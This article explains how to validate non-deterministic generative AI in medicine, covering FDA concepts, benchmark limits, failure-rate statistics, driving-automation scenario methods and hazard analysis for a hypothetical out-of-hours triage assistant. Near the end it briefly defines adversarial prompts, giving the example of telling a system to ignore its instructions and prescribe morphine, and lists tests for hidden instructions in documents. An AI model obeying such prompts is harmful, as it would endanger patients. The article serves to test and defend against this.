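# Scenario-based validation of non-deterministic AI systems in medicine

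## Validation and what generative models change

Scenario-based validation tests a system by placing it in described situations of use and judging how it behaves in each. It has become important in medicine with the arrival of generative models, AI systems that produce new text or images, whereas older medical software picked an answer from a short fixed list. A generative model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, which engineers call non-determinism, and its users can type whatever they like. The established methods for testing medical software were developed for programs that accept a narrow range of inputs and give consistent outputs.

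### Verification and validation

Validation means showing with evidence that a system meets its intended users' needs in its intended use. The US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), distinguished software validation from verification in its guidance *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002). Verification is the narrower check that the output of each development stage meets the requirements specified for that stage.

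Suppose the specification of a hospital heart monitor calls for an alarm within two seconds of the pulse passing 130. An engineer can verify that with a signal generator and a stopwatch. The monitor would still fail validation if the alarm were useless on the ward, either because 130 is the wrong threshold for the patients there or because the alarm sounds so often that the nurses have stopped listening.

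FDA's definition of validation requires that specifications fit user needs and intended uses, and that requirements "can be consistently fulfilled". Consistency is seldom the hard part of validating ordinary software, since a program that handles an input correctly today will normally do so tomorrow. For generative models, demonstrating consistency becomes a large part of validation.

FDA wrote that a developer "cannot test forever" and that it is hard to know how much evidence is enough. It therefore treated validation as a matter of reaching a level of confidence, which should be higher where the software could do more harm. Later changes to the software can undermine that confidence. FDA examined 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them to software failures. In 192 of those, the manufacturer had introduced the defect by changing the software after its first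 release.

All of this depends on the intended use. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for the agency's advisers on digital health, defines it as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for a product's labelling. Their statements, the product's design or the way they distribute it can show that intent. A program that checks photographs of adults' retinas for diabetic eye disease has a narrow intended use. Good results in adults with diabetes may support that use, but a buyer could learn little from them about how the program performs in children.

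### Testing a conventional classifier

The eye program is a diagnostic classifier, which sorts each case into one of a few categories, here "disease" or "no disease". To validate it, a team might collect 1,000 photographs from patients like those the program is meant for. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) recommend taking cases consecutively, as they come to the clinic, because a hand-picked set tends to leave out the doubtful ones. A panel of eye specialists then gives every photograph one label. These labels are the reference standard that the team will score the program against.

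The photographs must also be held out, meaning that the developers never used them to build or adjust the program. The word "validation" can be confusing here, because AI developers often use it for tuning a model during development. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance, advises manufacturers against that usage and reserves "test data" for data that plays no part in development. The draft takes its definition of validation from the US quality regulation for devices. In February 2026, the international standard ISO 13485 replaced most of that regulation, with requirements that FDA considers substantially similar.

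The program processes each photograph once and the team counts the results. Say that 50 of the 1,000 photographs show disease. The program flags 45 of those 50, and it correctly clears 855 of the 950 healthy eyes. Two figures describe this performance:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of diseased cases that the program flags: 45 ÷ 50 = 90%.
- **Specificity** is the share of healthy cases that it clears: 855 ÷ 950 = 90%.

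Plain accuracy, the share of cases a program gets right, can mislead when a disease is rare. McKinney and colleagues give the example of a condition present in 5% of records, where a model that always outputs "negative" is 95% accurate but misses every positive case. The eye photographs have the same proportion of disease. The working program is right on 900 of them, or 90%, so a program that always returned "no disease" would be more accurate but miss all 50 patients.

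In software engineering, a test oracle is the rule or person that decides whether an output is acceptable. The oracle for the eye program simply compares the output with the label. The specialists did all the difficult judging beforehand, and a short script can repeat the scoring at any time with the same result.

### Curated benchmarks

A curated benchmark applies the same arrangement to a wider range of questions. It is a fixed set of test questions with agreed answers, and the results are usually reported as one average score. An early example for language models in medicine was MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. In *Regulatory Science Challenges for Generative AI Applications in Medical Devices*, a presentation from FDA's laboratories, Garcia and Badano (2024) credited benchmarks with being practical, large in scale and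 good for comparing models head to head. They named as drawbacks the limited range of tasks and data, and the risk that developers train their models to the test.

McKinney and colleagues add that once a benchmark is public, it may enter the training data of later models, in which case a high score partly reflects earlier exposure to the questions. Exam questions also measure factual recall better than usefulness in practice, and they usually present a single moment, whereas a real case unfolds over several steps. Newer collections are broader. MedHELM, for instance, covers 121 clinical tasks, from decision support to administration, although an average score can hide poor performance on a single task.

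A more basic difficulty for validation is that a benchmark score isn't tied to a particular intended use. A health service that wants patients to use a model at night needs evidence of how the model handles the messages patients write at night, and a score of 92% on exam questions doesn't provide it.

### Three assumptions that generative models break

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In an example from McKinney and colleagues, "Unreal!" may be split into three tokens, "Un", "real" and "!". The model computes how probable each possible next token is, given all the text so far. The software then picks one, usually with some element of chance, as the AI Alliance, an industry and research group, explains in its testing guide for software developers.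 The software adds that token to the text and the calculation repeats. A reply of a few paragraphs takes hundreds of these steps.

In a hypothetical example, a health service offers an assistant built on such a model in the evenings and at weekends, when doctors' practices are closed. A patient types a message about a health problem, and the assistant replies in ordinary prose with one of four pieces of advice: self-care at home, a routine appointment, same-day care, or an ambulance. Its intended use is to tell people how urgently they need care, not to diagnose them. FDA said in 2024 that it concentrates its oversight on products including software that gives patients diagnoses or treatment recommendations specific to their own case. This assistant would come close to that description or fall within it. In September 2026 the trade publication MedTech Dive reported that no medical device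 on the market yet used generative AI in a regulated way.

The assistant violates all three assumptions behind the procedure for the eye photographs: that testers can list the inputs, that each input has one right output, and that the same input always produces the same output.

Patients' messages vary more than retinal photographs, which can be blurred or badly lit but always show the same part of the body in a set format. A message may be three words or three pages long. It may be full of spelling mistakes, describe two complaints at once, or come from a mother writing about her child. In its 2024 paper, FDA noted that a device that accepts free text can receive a combination of inputs that never occurred during development, and called it unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input. It added that slightly rephrasing a request can change the response. A tester therefore cannot assume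 that one message represents all others with the same meaning.

A generative model's reply has no single correct wording, because there are many acceptable ways to tell someone to call an ambulance. A reply can also be only partly right, for example if it gives the correct urgency but recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller. Where no single correct text exists, McKinney and colleagues describe scoring against a rubric, a list of criteria that human experts or another language model apply to each reply. The expert or model acting as the test oracle then has to use judgement during scoring, and that judgement can be wrong. Garcia and Badano found expert evaluation adaptable and directly relevant to clinical work, but also expensive, subjective and highly variable.

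Testers could get around some of this by reducing each reply to its advice and scoring the assistant as a classifier with four categories. This is worth doing, and it recovers much of the older method, including a measure close to sensitivity for emergencies. But it ignores the rest of the reply, and it does not settle the right category for messages where competent doctors would disagree about whether to advise same-day care or a routine appointment.

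FDA's paper described generative products as ones that "can be intended to provide variable outputs for the same inputs". This makes the variation part of the design, whereas in a conventional program it would be a fault. FDA contrasted these products with non-generative models, whose results are generally reproducible. The paper's glossary defines a "locked model" as one that gives the same output each time it receives the same input and that does not change with use. These two properties go together in a conventional classifier, but the developer of a generative model may freeze every parameter and still get different replies to identical messages.

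A single pass through the test set was enough for the eye program, but it therefore shows only one of the replies the assistant might have given to each message. If the assistant correctly advises an ambulance for a message nine times in ten, a tester who sends that message once has a 90% chance of missing the error.

Variable and open-ended output also makes a product's intended use harder to define. The FDA gave the example of a product that summarises a conversation between a patient and a clinician. If the summary contains a diagnosis that nobody mentioned, the product's function has shifted from recording the visit to something like medical practice, although its label has not changed. The out-of-hours assistant could do the same by naming a disease when it was meant only to judge urgency. Testers therefore have to check for output that goes beyond the intended use as well as for wrong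 answers.

Sources differ on how much of the older practice still works for generative models. Aleti (2023), in *Software Testing of Generative AI Systems*, argued that systems able to produce novel outputs need novel approaches to testing. FDA took a more conservative position in 2024, saying that current quantitative methods may still work for some generative devices, particularly where the manufacturer restricts inputs and outputs, and that other devices may need new methods. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance, goes somewhat further. According to Digital Health Insights, which quotes from the paper, the agency now warns that methods developed for bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not be appropriate for these devices. McKinney and colleagues find that evaluators of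 language models keep returning to familiar questions about the study's aim, the reference standard and the number of cases. The held-out set and the reference standard seem worth keeping, but the list of isolated inputs, each with one label and one attempt, needs replacing.

### Scenario, vignette, variant and run

Scenario testing replaces that list with described situations, which testers can reword and repeat. It needs four terms.

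| Term | Meaning | Example for the out-of-hours assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A described situation of use, with the behaviour expected of the system and the harm it could cause | Late on a Saturday, a man of 58 has had a tight chest for forty minutes and is sweating. The assistant should advise an ambulance. Anything less could leave a heart attack untreated. |
| Vignette | A short written patient case, the usual way of putting a clinical scenario to a model | "I'm 58. My chest has felt tight for 40 minutes and I'm sweating a lot." |
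| Variant | A scenario with one thing changed on purpose, such as its wording, its framing or the facts supplied | The same message with one sentence added: "It's probably something I ate." |
| Run | One execution of the system on one input | A tester sends the message once and saves the reply. |

The model receives only the scenario's vignette. The scenario also specifies the expected advice and the possible harm, which the testers need in order to judge whether the assistant handled the case well.

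A variant changes one thing so that testers can trace its effect. If they added the remark about food and removed the sweating in the same message, and the advice then changed from calling an ambulance to seeking same-day care, they could not tell which change was responsible. Even with a single change, two replies may differ by chance, so testers need to run each message several times before they attribute the difference to the wording.

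Suppose testers send the original message and four variants ten times each. They then have 50 replies to score, all about the same man with a tight chest. The scores can show how consistently the assistant handles his case, but the testers need another scenario to learn how it handles a woman with a sudden severe headache.

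## Why testing every case is impossible

The fifty replies about the man with the tight chest cover only one patient. Testing every patient and every message is already hard because the possible inputs are unlimited, many replies are acceptable, and replies vary between runs. Two further reasons not to try are that serious failures are rare and that updates make old results outdated.

Suppose the assistant's advice should depend on 20 findings that are either present or absent, such as chest pain, sweating, fever and a stiff neck. These findings make 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. If testers write each combination in ten wordings and run each wording ten times, they need about 105 million runs. Computers could produce that many replies, but a doctor who judged one a minute would need 1.75 million hours, roughly a thousand working years.

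Many of these combinations would never occur in a real patient. But the count leaves out the patient's age, how long the symptoms have lasted and what medicines the patient takes. Ten wordings are also a tiny share of the ways people describe feeling ill.

Engineers who test physical structures can skip most cases. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will carry 30, so one test covers many loads. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that software lacks this continuity. It fails on "specific, non-obvious combinations of events" rather than under too much measurable stress. An AI assistant may handle chest pain with sweating correctly and still go wrong when the patient also mentions a heavy dinner.

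Scoring the replies would take a doctor a thousand years because each message can have many acceptable replies. If each message had only one correct reply, a script could do the scoring overnight.

Ten runs per wording may also be too few. Suppose the assistant gives dangerously mild advice in one out of every 50 replies to a certain message. The chance that ten runs all look fine is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so testers would usually miss the problem.

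Failures that are rare across all messages are even harder to find, and developers have presumably fixed the common ones before they consider releasing a product. Littlewood and Strigini cited data on some large conventional systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Updates also limit how long testers can spend on any one version. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a bad repair can reduce a program's reliability by any amount, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is another long run without failures. A new version of a language model raises the same doubt about every reply, and the supplier may release it before testers have finished with the previous version.

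### The rule of three

Since testers have to stop somewhere, they need to know how much a limited number of successful runs can prove. Suppose they draw *n* messages independently from real use, run each once and find no serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, a single run succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this clean record is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

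(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A system with a higher failure rate than that would complete all *n* runs without failure less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the runs can't show it.

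Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications at all after keyhole operations. They gave it for series of more than 30 patients. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe it as very accurate when *n* is large. The exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), bears this out:

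| Runs without a failure | Bound from 3/*n* | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0998% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.00999% |

Testers therefore need about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that the assistant fails seriously in fewer than one in 10,000 messages. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and they need about 47,000 runs in total with no second failure. The runs must also be independent. Sending the same message 30,000 times would give a bound for that message alone.

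### Aircraft and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure every ten billion hours. They calculated that a test of a single copy would take more than 1.1 million years, on average, to reach its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

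They also considered whether testers could save time by removing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how well a period without failures predicts future reliability. If an observer knows nothing else about a program, 1,000 hours without a failure justify only even odds of another 1,000. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require observing a billion failure-free hours first. Strong evidence from other sources could reduce the observation time, but they doubted that software developers usually have it.

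In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the argument to driverless cars, starting from the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles (three divided by the death rate) without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. To show that the cars are 20% safer, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and would also need other methods, including simulation and scenario testing.

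Injuries are much easier to study because they are more frequent. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the required failure-free distance drops to 3.9 million miles, which the same fleet could drive in two months.

The robotaxi company Waymo has since come close to the larger figure, with 271 million driverless miles reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). By Waymo's own count, relayed in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. An independent study of roughly 50 million of Waymo's miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 crashes where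 human drivers would have had 203, a difference too large to put down to chance. Human drivers would have caused about half a death on average over the same distance, so a record with no deaths would show very little about fatal crashes.

A medical assistant is easier to test than an aircraft. A target of one serious failure in 10,000 messages is far less strict than one in a billion hours, and testers can send thousands of messages at once. Butler and Finelli conceded that testing is feasible for a system that receives few inputs in use but runs quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.32 years. But they added that someone must decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

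Cheaper computing has made that point more important. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still stood by their basic message. They accepted that engineers could now simulate far more testing, but noted that confidence would then depend on trustworthy testing equipment and a trustworthy test oracle. A doctor spending a minute on each reply could check 30,000 of the assistant's replies in 500 hours, which a health service could afford. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, those replies would contain about three serious failures. A doctor who misjudged one reply in 1,000 would make about 30 mistakes, ten times the number of failures.

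Engineers disagree about how far to trust such numbers. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that some safety specialists reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, because they think such figures tempt people to delude themselves. Ashmore argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability. Other writers had often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a limit of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but the two denied having set a fixed limit. In their view, it depends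 on the system, the evidence available and the money for testing.

### What a random sample can do

Nobody ever tested conventional software exhaustively either. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers accepts about 18 quintillion (1.8 × 10¹⁹) different pairs, yet accountants rely on such programs. If validation required testing every case, spreadsheets and heart monitors could not be validated either. FDA accepted this in 2002, when it asked for a level of confidence instead of complete coverage.

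Testers of a conventional program can use its code to choose which cases to test. If a heart monitor's code compares the pulse with 130, they can test 129, 130 and 131. The code also shows that the monitor treats 140 and 150 alike, so testing one of them is enough. A language model has billions of numerical parameters and no line of code that separates chest pain needing an ambulance from chest pain that can wait. Its testers have to find out by experiment which messages it treats alike, and this takes several runs.

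A more practical approach is to test a random sample of messages, much as an opinion poll of 1,000 people can estimate the views of a whole country. Suppose a health service draws 1,000 messages at random from real use and sends each to the assistant once, and doctors approve 900 of the replies. The assistant's success rate is then about 90%, with a 95% margin of error of roughly two percentage points either way. The margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on how many different messages patients could write.

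The sample also accounts for variation in wording, because it contains patients' own phrasings in their natural proportions. Each run is a random draw from the replies patients would actually receive, so one run per message is enough to estimate average performance, and the 105 million runs are unnecessary for that purpose.

Testers also rarely start from complete ignorance. A researcher argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, that Kalra and Paddock's reasoning was unrealistic on this point because nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. The researcher's group therefore calculated how much the miles driven add to that confidence. Strong claims were still hard to prove, and the result depended heavily on how much confidence the developers could justify at the start.

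A random sample has to come from the environment in which the system will be used. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a reliability figure applies to a product in a particular environment, and that engineers had no way to convert it for another. Before launch, the assistant has received no messages to sample. The service might use records of its telephone calls instead, but people may describe their symptoms differently when speaking to a nurse than when typing to the assistant.

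Rare emergencies are a more serious problem. Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from someone having a heart attack. A random sample of 30,000 messages would then contain about 30 heart attacks. The assistant could mishandle every one and still be right on 99.9% of messages. Even if it handled all 30 correctly, the rule of three would show only that its failure rate for heart attacks was below about 10%. An assistant that told one heart attack patient in 15 to go back to bed would still have a 13% chance of handling all 30 correctly.

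Testers would need 3,000 heart attack messages to bring the bound for heart attacks down to one in 1,000, and they would have to sample three million messages at random to find that many. Collecting or writing 3,000 different ones on purpose would be far quicker. This is the main reason to choose scenarios deliberately, although the results no longer show the assistant's average performance in ordinary use.

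### What benchmark scores leave out

Developers of curated benchmarks choose questions for reasons such as the availability of a clear answer or the wish to cover many diseases. The benchmarks contain thousands of questions, but they are not the random sample that testers need.

*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to be more realistic than MedQA. It contains 1,407 cases with 6,605 questions, based on case reports that medical journals published in the first half of 2025. Its developers grouped diseases into 72 clusters and aimed for 20 cases from each, favouring a variety of diseases so that common ones would not dominate. This gives good coverage of medicine, but the average score weights a rare tumour and an everyday infection by their places in the classification, not by how many patients have them. Doctors also tend to publish a case because something about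 it was unusual.

The form of the questions is unrepresentative too. In *Beyond MedQA*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed medical datasets and found that most supply precise background information and ask the model to choose from a list. Doctors often start with incomplete information and face open questions. Some researchers have converted exam questions into conversations in which the model has to ask a simulated patient for the history and request laboratory tests. Xiao and colleagues report that models score significantly lower when they have to gather information this way, even on the same cases.

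A fixed list of options can also inflate a model's score, since random guessing gets 25% of answers right on average when there are four options. Some newer benchmarks offer ten, which cuts this to 10%.

Contamination, a model's earlier exposure to test questions, can also inflate scores on older questions. Wang and colleagues compared models on cases from before and after their knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which their training data end. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored up to 45.0% on the older cases and nearly ten percentage points less on the newer ones. The drop could be due to contamination or to changes in medicine that left the model's knowledge out of date, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. Either way, the score on older cases overstated how well the model would handle new patients.

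An average score also doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), Sun, Gibbons and colleagues describe an experiment with Japan's medical licensing examinations. GPT-4 passed, but the researchers found that language models sometimes picked "prohibited choices", options that a doctor must never take. Such an answer could kill a patient, but an accuracy score counts it the same as getting an enzyme's name wrong. Sun and colleagues argue that benchmark scores have little explanatory power, because they don't show how a model fails, and little predictive power for tasks outside the benchmark.

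Evidence on the gap between benchmark scores and clinical performance is mostly indirect. The simulated consultations are closer to practice than the exam questions, but the "patient" is a program that looks up its answers in the dataset. To learn how a model affects real care, researchers have to study it in a clinic. McKinney and colleagues describe a sequence of studies that starts with benchmarks on existing data, moves to silent deployment, in which the model runs on live cases without influencing care, and ends with a randomised comparison with routine care.

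### The case for keeping benchmarks

Sun and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but improve them with methods from psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and traits. Item response theory, for example, uses a test-taker's ability and a question's properties, such as its difficulty, to estimate the probability of a correct answer. Developers can use it to put results from different sets of questions on one scale, so they can replace questions that have leaked into training data and still compare new models with old ones.

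Another proposal is to identify the abilities that underlie test scores. Sun and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 language tasks in which three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) accounted for 82% of the variation between models. Profiling a model by such factors might help testers predict how it will do on a task that no benchmark includes. But Sun and colleagues warn that categories developed for human minds may not fit AI systems.

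Regularly updating a benchmark is a simpler defence against contamination, and *LiveClin* is meant to be updated twice a year. For the first edition, 239 doctors spent 1,772 hours checking questions, at a cost of about $42,000. Once the questions exist, though, a script can score a new model on all of them with no further work from the doctors.

This makes a benchmark useful where large human-scored studies are weakest. A health service can rerun it on the day a supplier updates the model, and a sudden drop in the score would be reason enough to hold the update back. Low scores are also more conclusive than high ones. If a model can't recognise a heart attack in a clear multiple-choice exam question, the service can reject it without paying doctors to read 30,000 replies.

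## What a scenario is and how a set is built

Testers who choose scenarios deliberately can test heart attacks and other rare emergencies directly. They must then decide what each scenario should include and when they have written enough. A complete scenario has five parts, shown here for a woman who writes to the out-of-hours assistant about a headache.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| User and setting | A woman of 44, alone at home on a Sunday evening, typing on her phone |
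| Input | "Worst headache of my life, came on in seconds while I was washing up. Can I take ibuprofen?" |
| Expected behaviour | The assistant advises an ambulance, in any clear wording, and does not suggest trying a painkiller first. |
| Hazard | The assistant answers the question about ibuprofen and recommends rest. |
| Severity | Possibly fatal, because a headache this sudden can come from bleeding around the brain |

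The user and setting are not part of the input, but they affect what counts as good advice. A reply that tells this woman to have someone drive her to hospital is of little use if she is alone.

The expected behaviour must allow many different replies but rule out dangerous ones. Car engineers face a milder version of this problem. Their functional safety standard, ISO 26262, requires a test specification to give the expected behaviour "including acceptable variations", according to *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018).

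Testers can judge severity before they run anything, but they have to run the scenario to learn how often the assistant makes the mistake. Under ISO 26262, engineers also rate exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the people involved could still prevent the harm). Both ratings can be applied to the headache. Exposure is low because few messages describe one like it, but controllability is also low because a woman on her own has nobody beside her to question bad advice.

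### Benchmark items, test cases and adversarial prompts

A benchmark item on the same illness might describe a sudden severe headache and list four diagnoses, from which the system must pick the most likely. The item has a correct answer, but it doesn't specify a user or a harm.

A conventional software test case pairs an exact input with an exact output, such as a pulse of 131 and an alarm within two seconds. Engineers who test automated cars use the term more broadly. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as "a scenario enriched with pass/fail criteria". Here, a scenario describes only what happens on the road, and engineers add the required response later. A clinical scenario with all five parts is therefore closer to what they call a test case.

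An adversarial prompt is text written to make a system break its rules, for instance by telling it to ignore its instructions and prescribe morphine. A scenario usually describes something a patient might do with no such aim, but the two overlap. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), Feier, Kocaman and colleagues apply what they call adversarial transformations to clinical scenarios, including missing context and conflicting details, though patients often leave things out and contradict themselves without meaning any harm.

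ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), an international standard for cars, covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while supervising an automated system, but excludes cyberattacks and deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use. By the same reasoning, the scenario set for a medical assistant intended only for adult patients should include a mother asking about her baby. Attempts to obtain other patients' records belong in separate security tests.

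### Origins in driving automation

Scenario testing of automated cars grew out of the mileage problem that Kalra and Paddock described. Menzel and colleagues considered it uneconomic to validate highly automated cars by distance driven, and proposed deliberately varying the driving situations instead. Safety experts discuss situations in words, but a simulator needs numbers, so Menzel and colleagues described each scenario at three levels of detail.

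A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "a car follows a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve". A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, here the lane width, the curve radius and the positions of the two vehicles, and gives each a range. "Follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's. Engineers can also specify how likely each value is and which values go together. A concrete scenario picks one value for every parameter, and engineers can run a test only at this level.

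The same steps work for the out-of-hours assistant. "An older adult has chest pain in the evening" is a functional scenario. Adding an age range of 50 to 90, pain lasting from five minutes to twelve hours, and sweating present or absent makes it a logical scenario. One concrete scenario is a 58-year-old man who has had a tight chest for forty minutes and is sweating. In a simulator, such values would fix the input completely, but a patient could describe the same symptoms in countless ways. Clinical testers therefore have an extra step, writing the vignette, which restores much of the variety lost by fixing the values.

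The three levels have been used in industry. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that used a UN regulation to specify logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system.

The same field uses the term operational design domain, which ISO 21448 defines as the "specific conditions under which a given driving automation system is designed to function". A car might be designed for motorways in daylight, and the assistant for adults who write in English about a new complaint. The domain describes the intended use in enough detail for testers to see where it ends, and they also need scenarios outside it. The mother writing about her baby is outside the domain, and the expected behaviour is to send her promptly to a service that treats children.

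ISO 21448 deals with systems that cause harm even though nothing in them has broken. In one of its examples, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and stops the car on a motorway. The circumstance that leads to the mistake is called the triggering condition. Language models typically fail this way. The assistant can tell the woman with the headache to rest without any server crash or corrupted file, and the triggering condition may have been the question about ibuprofen.

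ISO (2022) followed this standard five months later with ISO 34502, a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation on motorways and similar roads. Engineers set safety objectives, define the relevant range of scenarios, and look within it for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. They then choose concrete values, run the tests and evaluate the results.

ISO 34502 describes two complementary ways to look for danger, starting either from the situations a system may meet or from the system itself. An analysis of situations hardly depends on how the product works, so testers can reuse much of it for other products. An analysis of the system is better at finding weaknesses in the technology. Both standards apply only to road vehicles, but each starting point has a counterpart in work on language models in health care.

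### From hazard analysis to a clinical set

In *MATRIX*, Lim, He and colleagues (2025) started from the situations. They work at the health technology company Ufonia, the University of York and Britain's NHS Improvement Academy. They built a library of scenarios for software that takes a patient's history in a routine conversation, for example after a cataract operation. They then used the library with a simulated patient and an automated grader to compare language models.

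They began by listing 17 patient input types, meaning kinds of things a patient might say or do. They drew these from clinical expertise, earlier deployments and behaviour at the edges of normal use. For example, a patient might mention a warning symptom, chat about the weather, ask whether the caller is human, or correct the software's summary at the end.

They stated what the software should do for each type, which gave 28 expected behaviours. For instance, when a patient disputes the summary, the software should accept the change and read the new version back.

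They then searched for ways each behaviour could go wrong, using a method called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design). SHARD adapts a technique from chemical engineering, where analysts ask what would happen if a pipe carried too much, too little or the wrong substance. The analysts take one expected behaviour at a time and combine it with a short list of guide words. The usual ones are omission, commission, early, late and value. Applied to the ambulance advice for the man with the tight chest, they might produce these deviations:

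| Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|
| Omission | The reply explains the causes of chest pain but doesn't say how urgent his case is. |
| Commission | The reply advises an ambulance and also tells him to double his blood pressure tablets. |
| Early | The assistant advises an ambulance at the words "chest pain", before he can add that it was last year. |
| Late | The assistant asks eight questions before it mentions an ambulance. |
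| Value | The reply advises same-day care. |

The guide words make analysts consider failures they might otherwise skip. Most people would think of a system assigning the wrong level of urgency, but they could more easily overlook one that gives the right advice only after eight questions.

Lim and colleagues refined the results in workshops with AI developers, a clinician and a safety practitioner. The finished library contains 40 "hazardous scenarios", their term for system behaviours that could lead to harm. For a patient with a warning symptom, these include false reassurance, a speculative diagnosis and a promise of something the software cannot do.

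The expected behaviour depends heavily on the intended use. For example, the library lists "asking them to call an ambulance" as incorrect or ungrounded emergency advice. Ufonia's software is supposed to pass on the emergency guidance set for its clinic, which may not include calling an ambulance. The out-of-hours assistant, however, would fail many of its most important scenarios if it never suggested an ambulance. A developer can therefore reuse the 17 input types fairly safely, but has to work out the expected behaviours from scratch.

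The library lacks severity ratings, so a repeated question counts as much as a missed emergency. For patients who make small talk, it lists exactly the same hazards as for patients whose speech is unintelligible. This looks like a copying error, and it leaves out the obvious danger that the software keeps chatting and never finishes the medical questions. Testers can catch such errors by checking that every expected behaviour has at least one hazard that violates it.

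An input type is still only a functional scenario. Lim and colleagues combined input types with clinical settings to obtain conversations. In one experiment, they paired each of eight types with each of ten settings, from hernia surgery to heart failure, which gave 80 combinations.

### Starting from the system's weaknesses

In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) instead began with the known ways language models fail. Zhou grouped these into six risk categories, drawing on published research, regulators' concerns and experience with an assistant that helps staff navigate a clinical research platform.

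The framework also divides the software around a model into three layers. The guardrail layer contains the filters and rules for what may go in or come out. The orchestration layer assembles the text that the model receives, including any documents it needs. The system layer is the rest of the application, such as the screen and the logs. Each category has its own tests, which concentrate on certain layers:

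| Risk category | Main tests | Main layers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | Questions with expert reference answers; checks of replies against source documents | Orchestration, system |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | Requests that the software should refuse or redirect | Guardrail, whole system |
| Privacy and security | Invented patient details planted to see whether they leak; hidden instructions in documents | All three |
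| Bias and unfairness | Pairs of messages that differ only in, say, the patient's sex | Orchestration, system |
| Instability under change | A fixed set of tests, rerun after every update | Orchestration, system |
| Adversarial use and misuse | Deliberate attacks; successful ones become permanent tests | All three |

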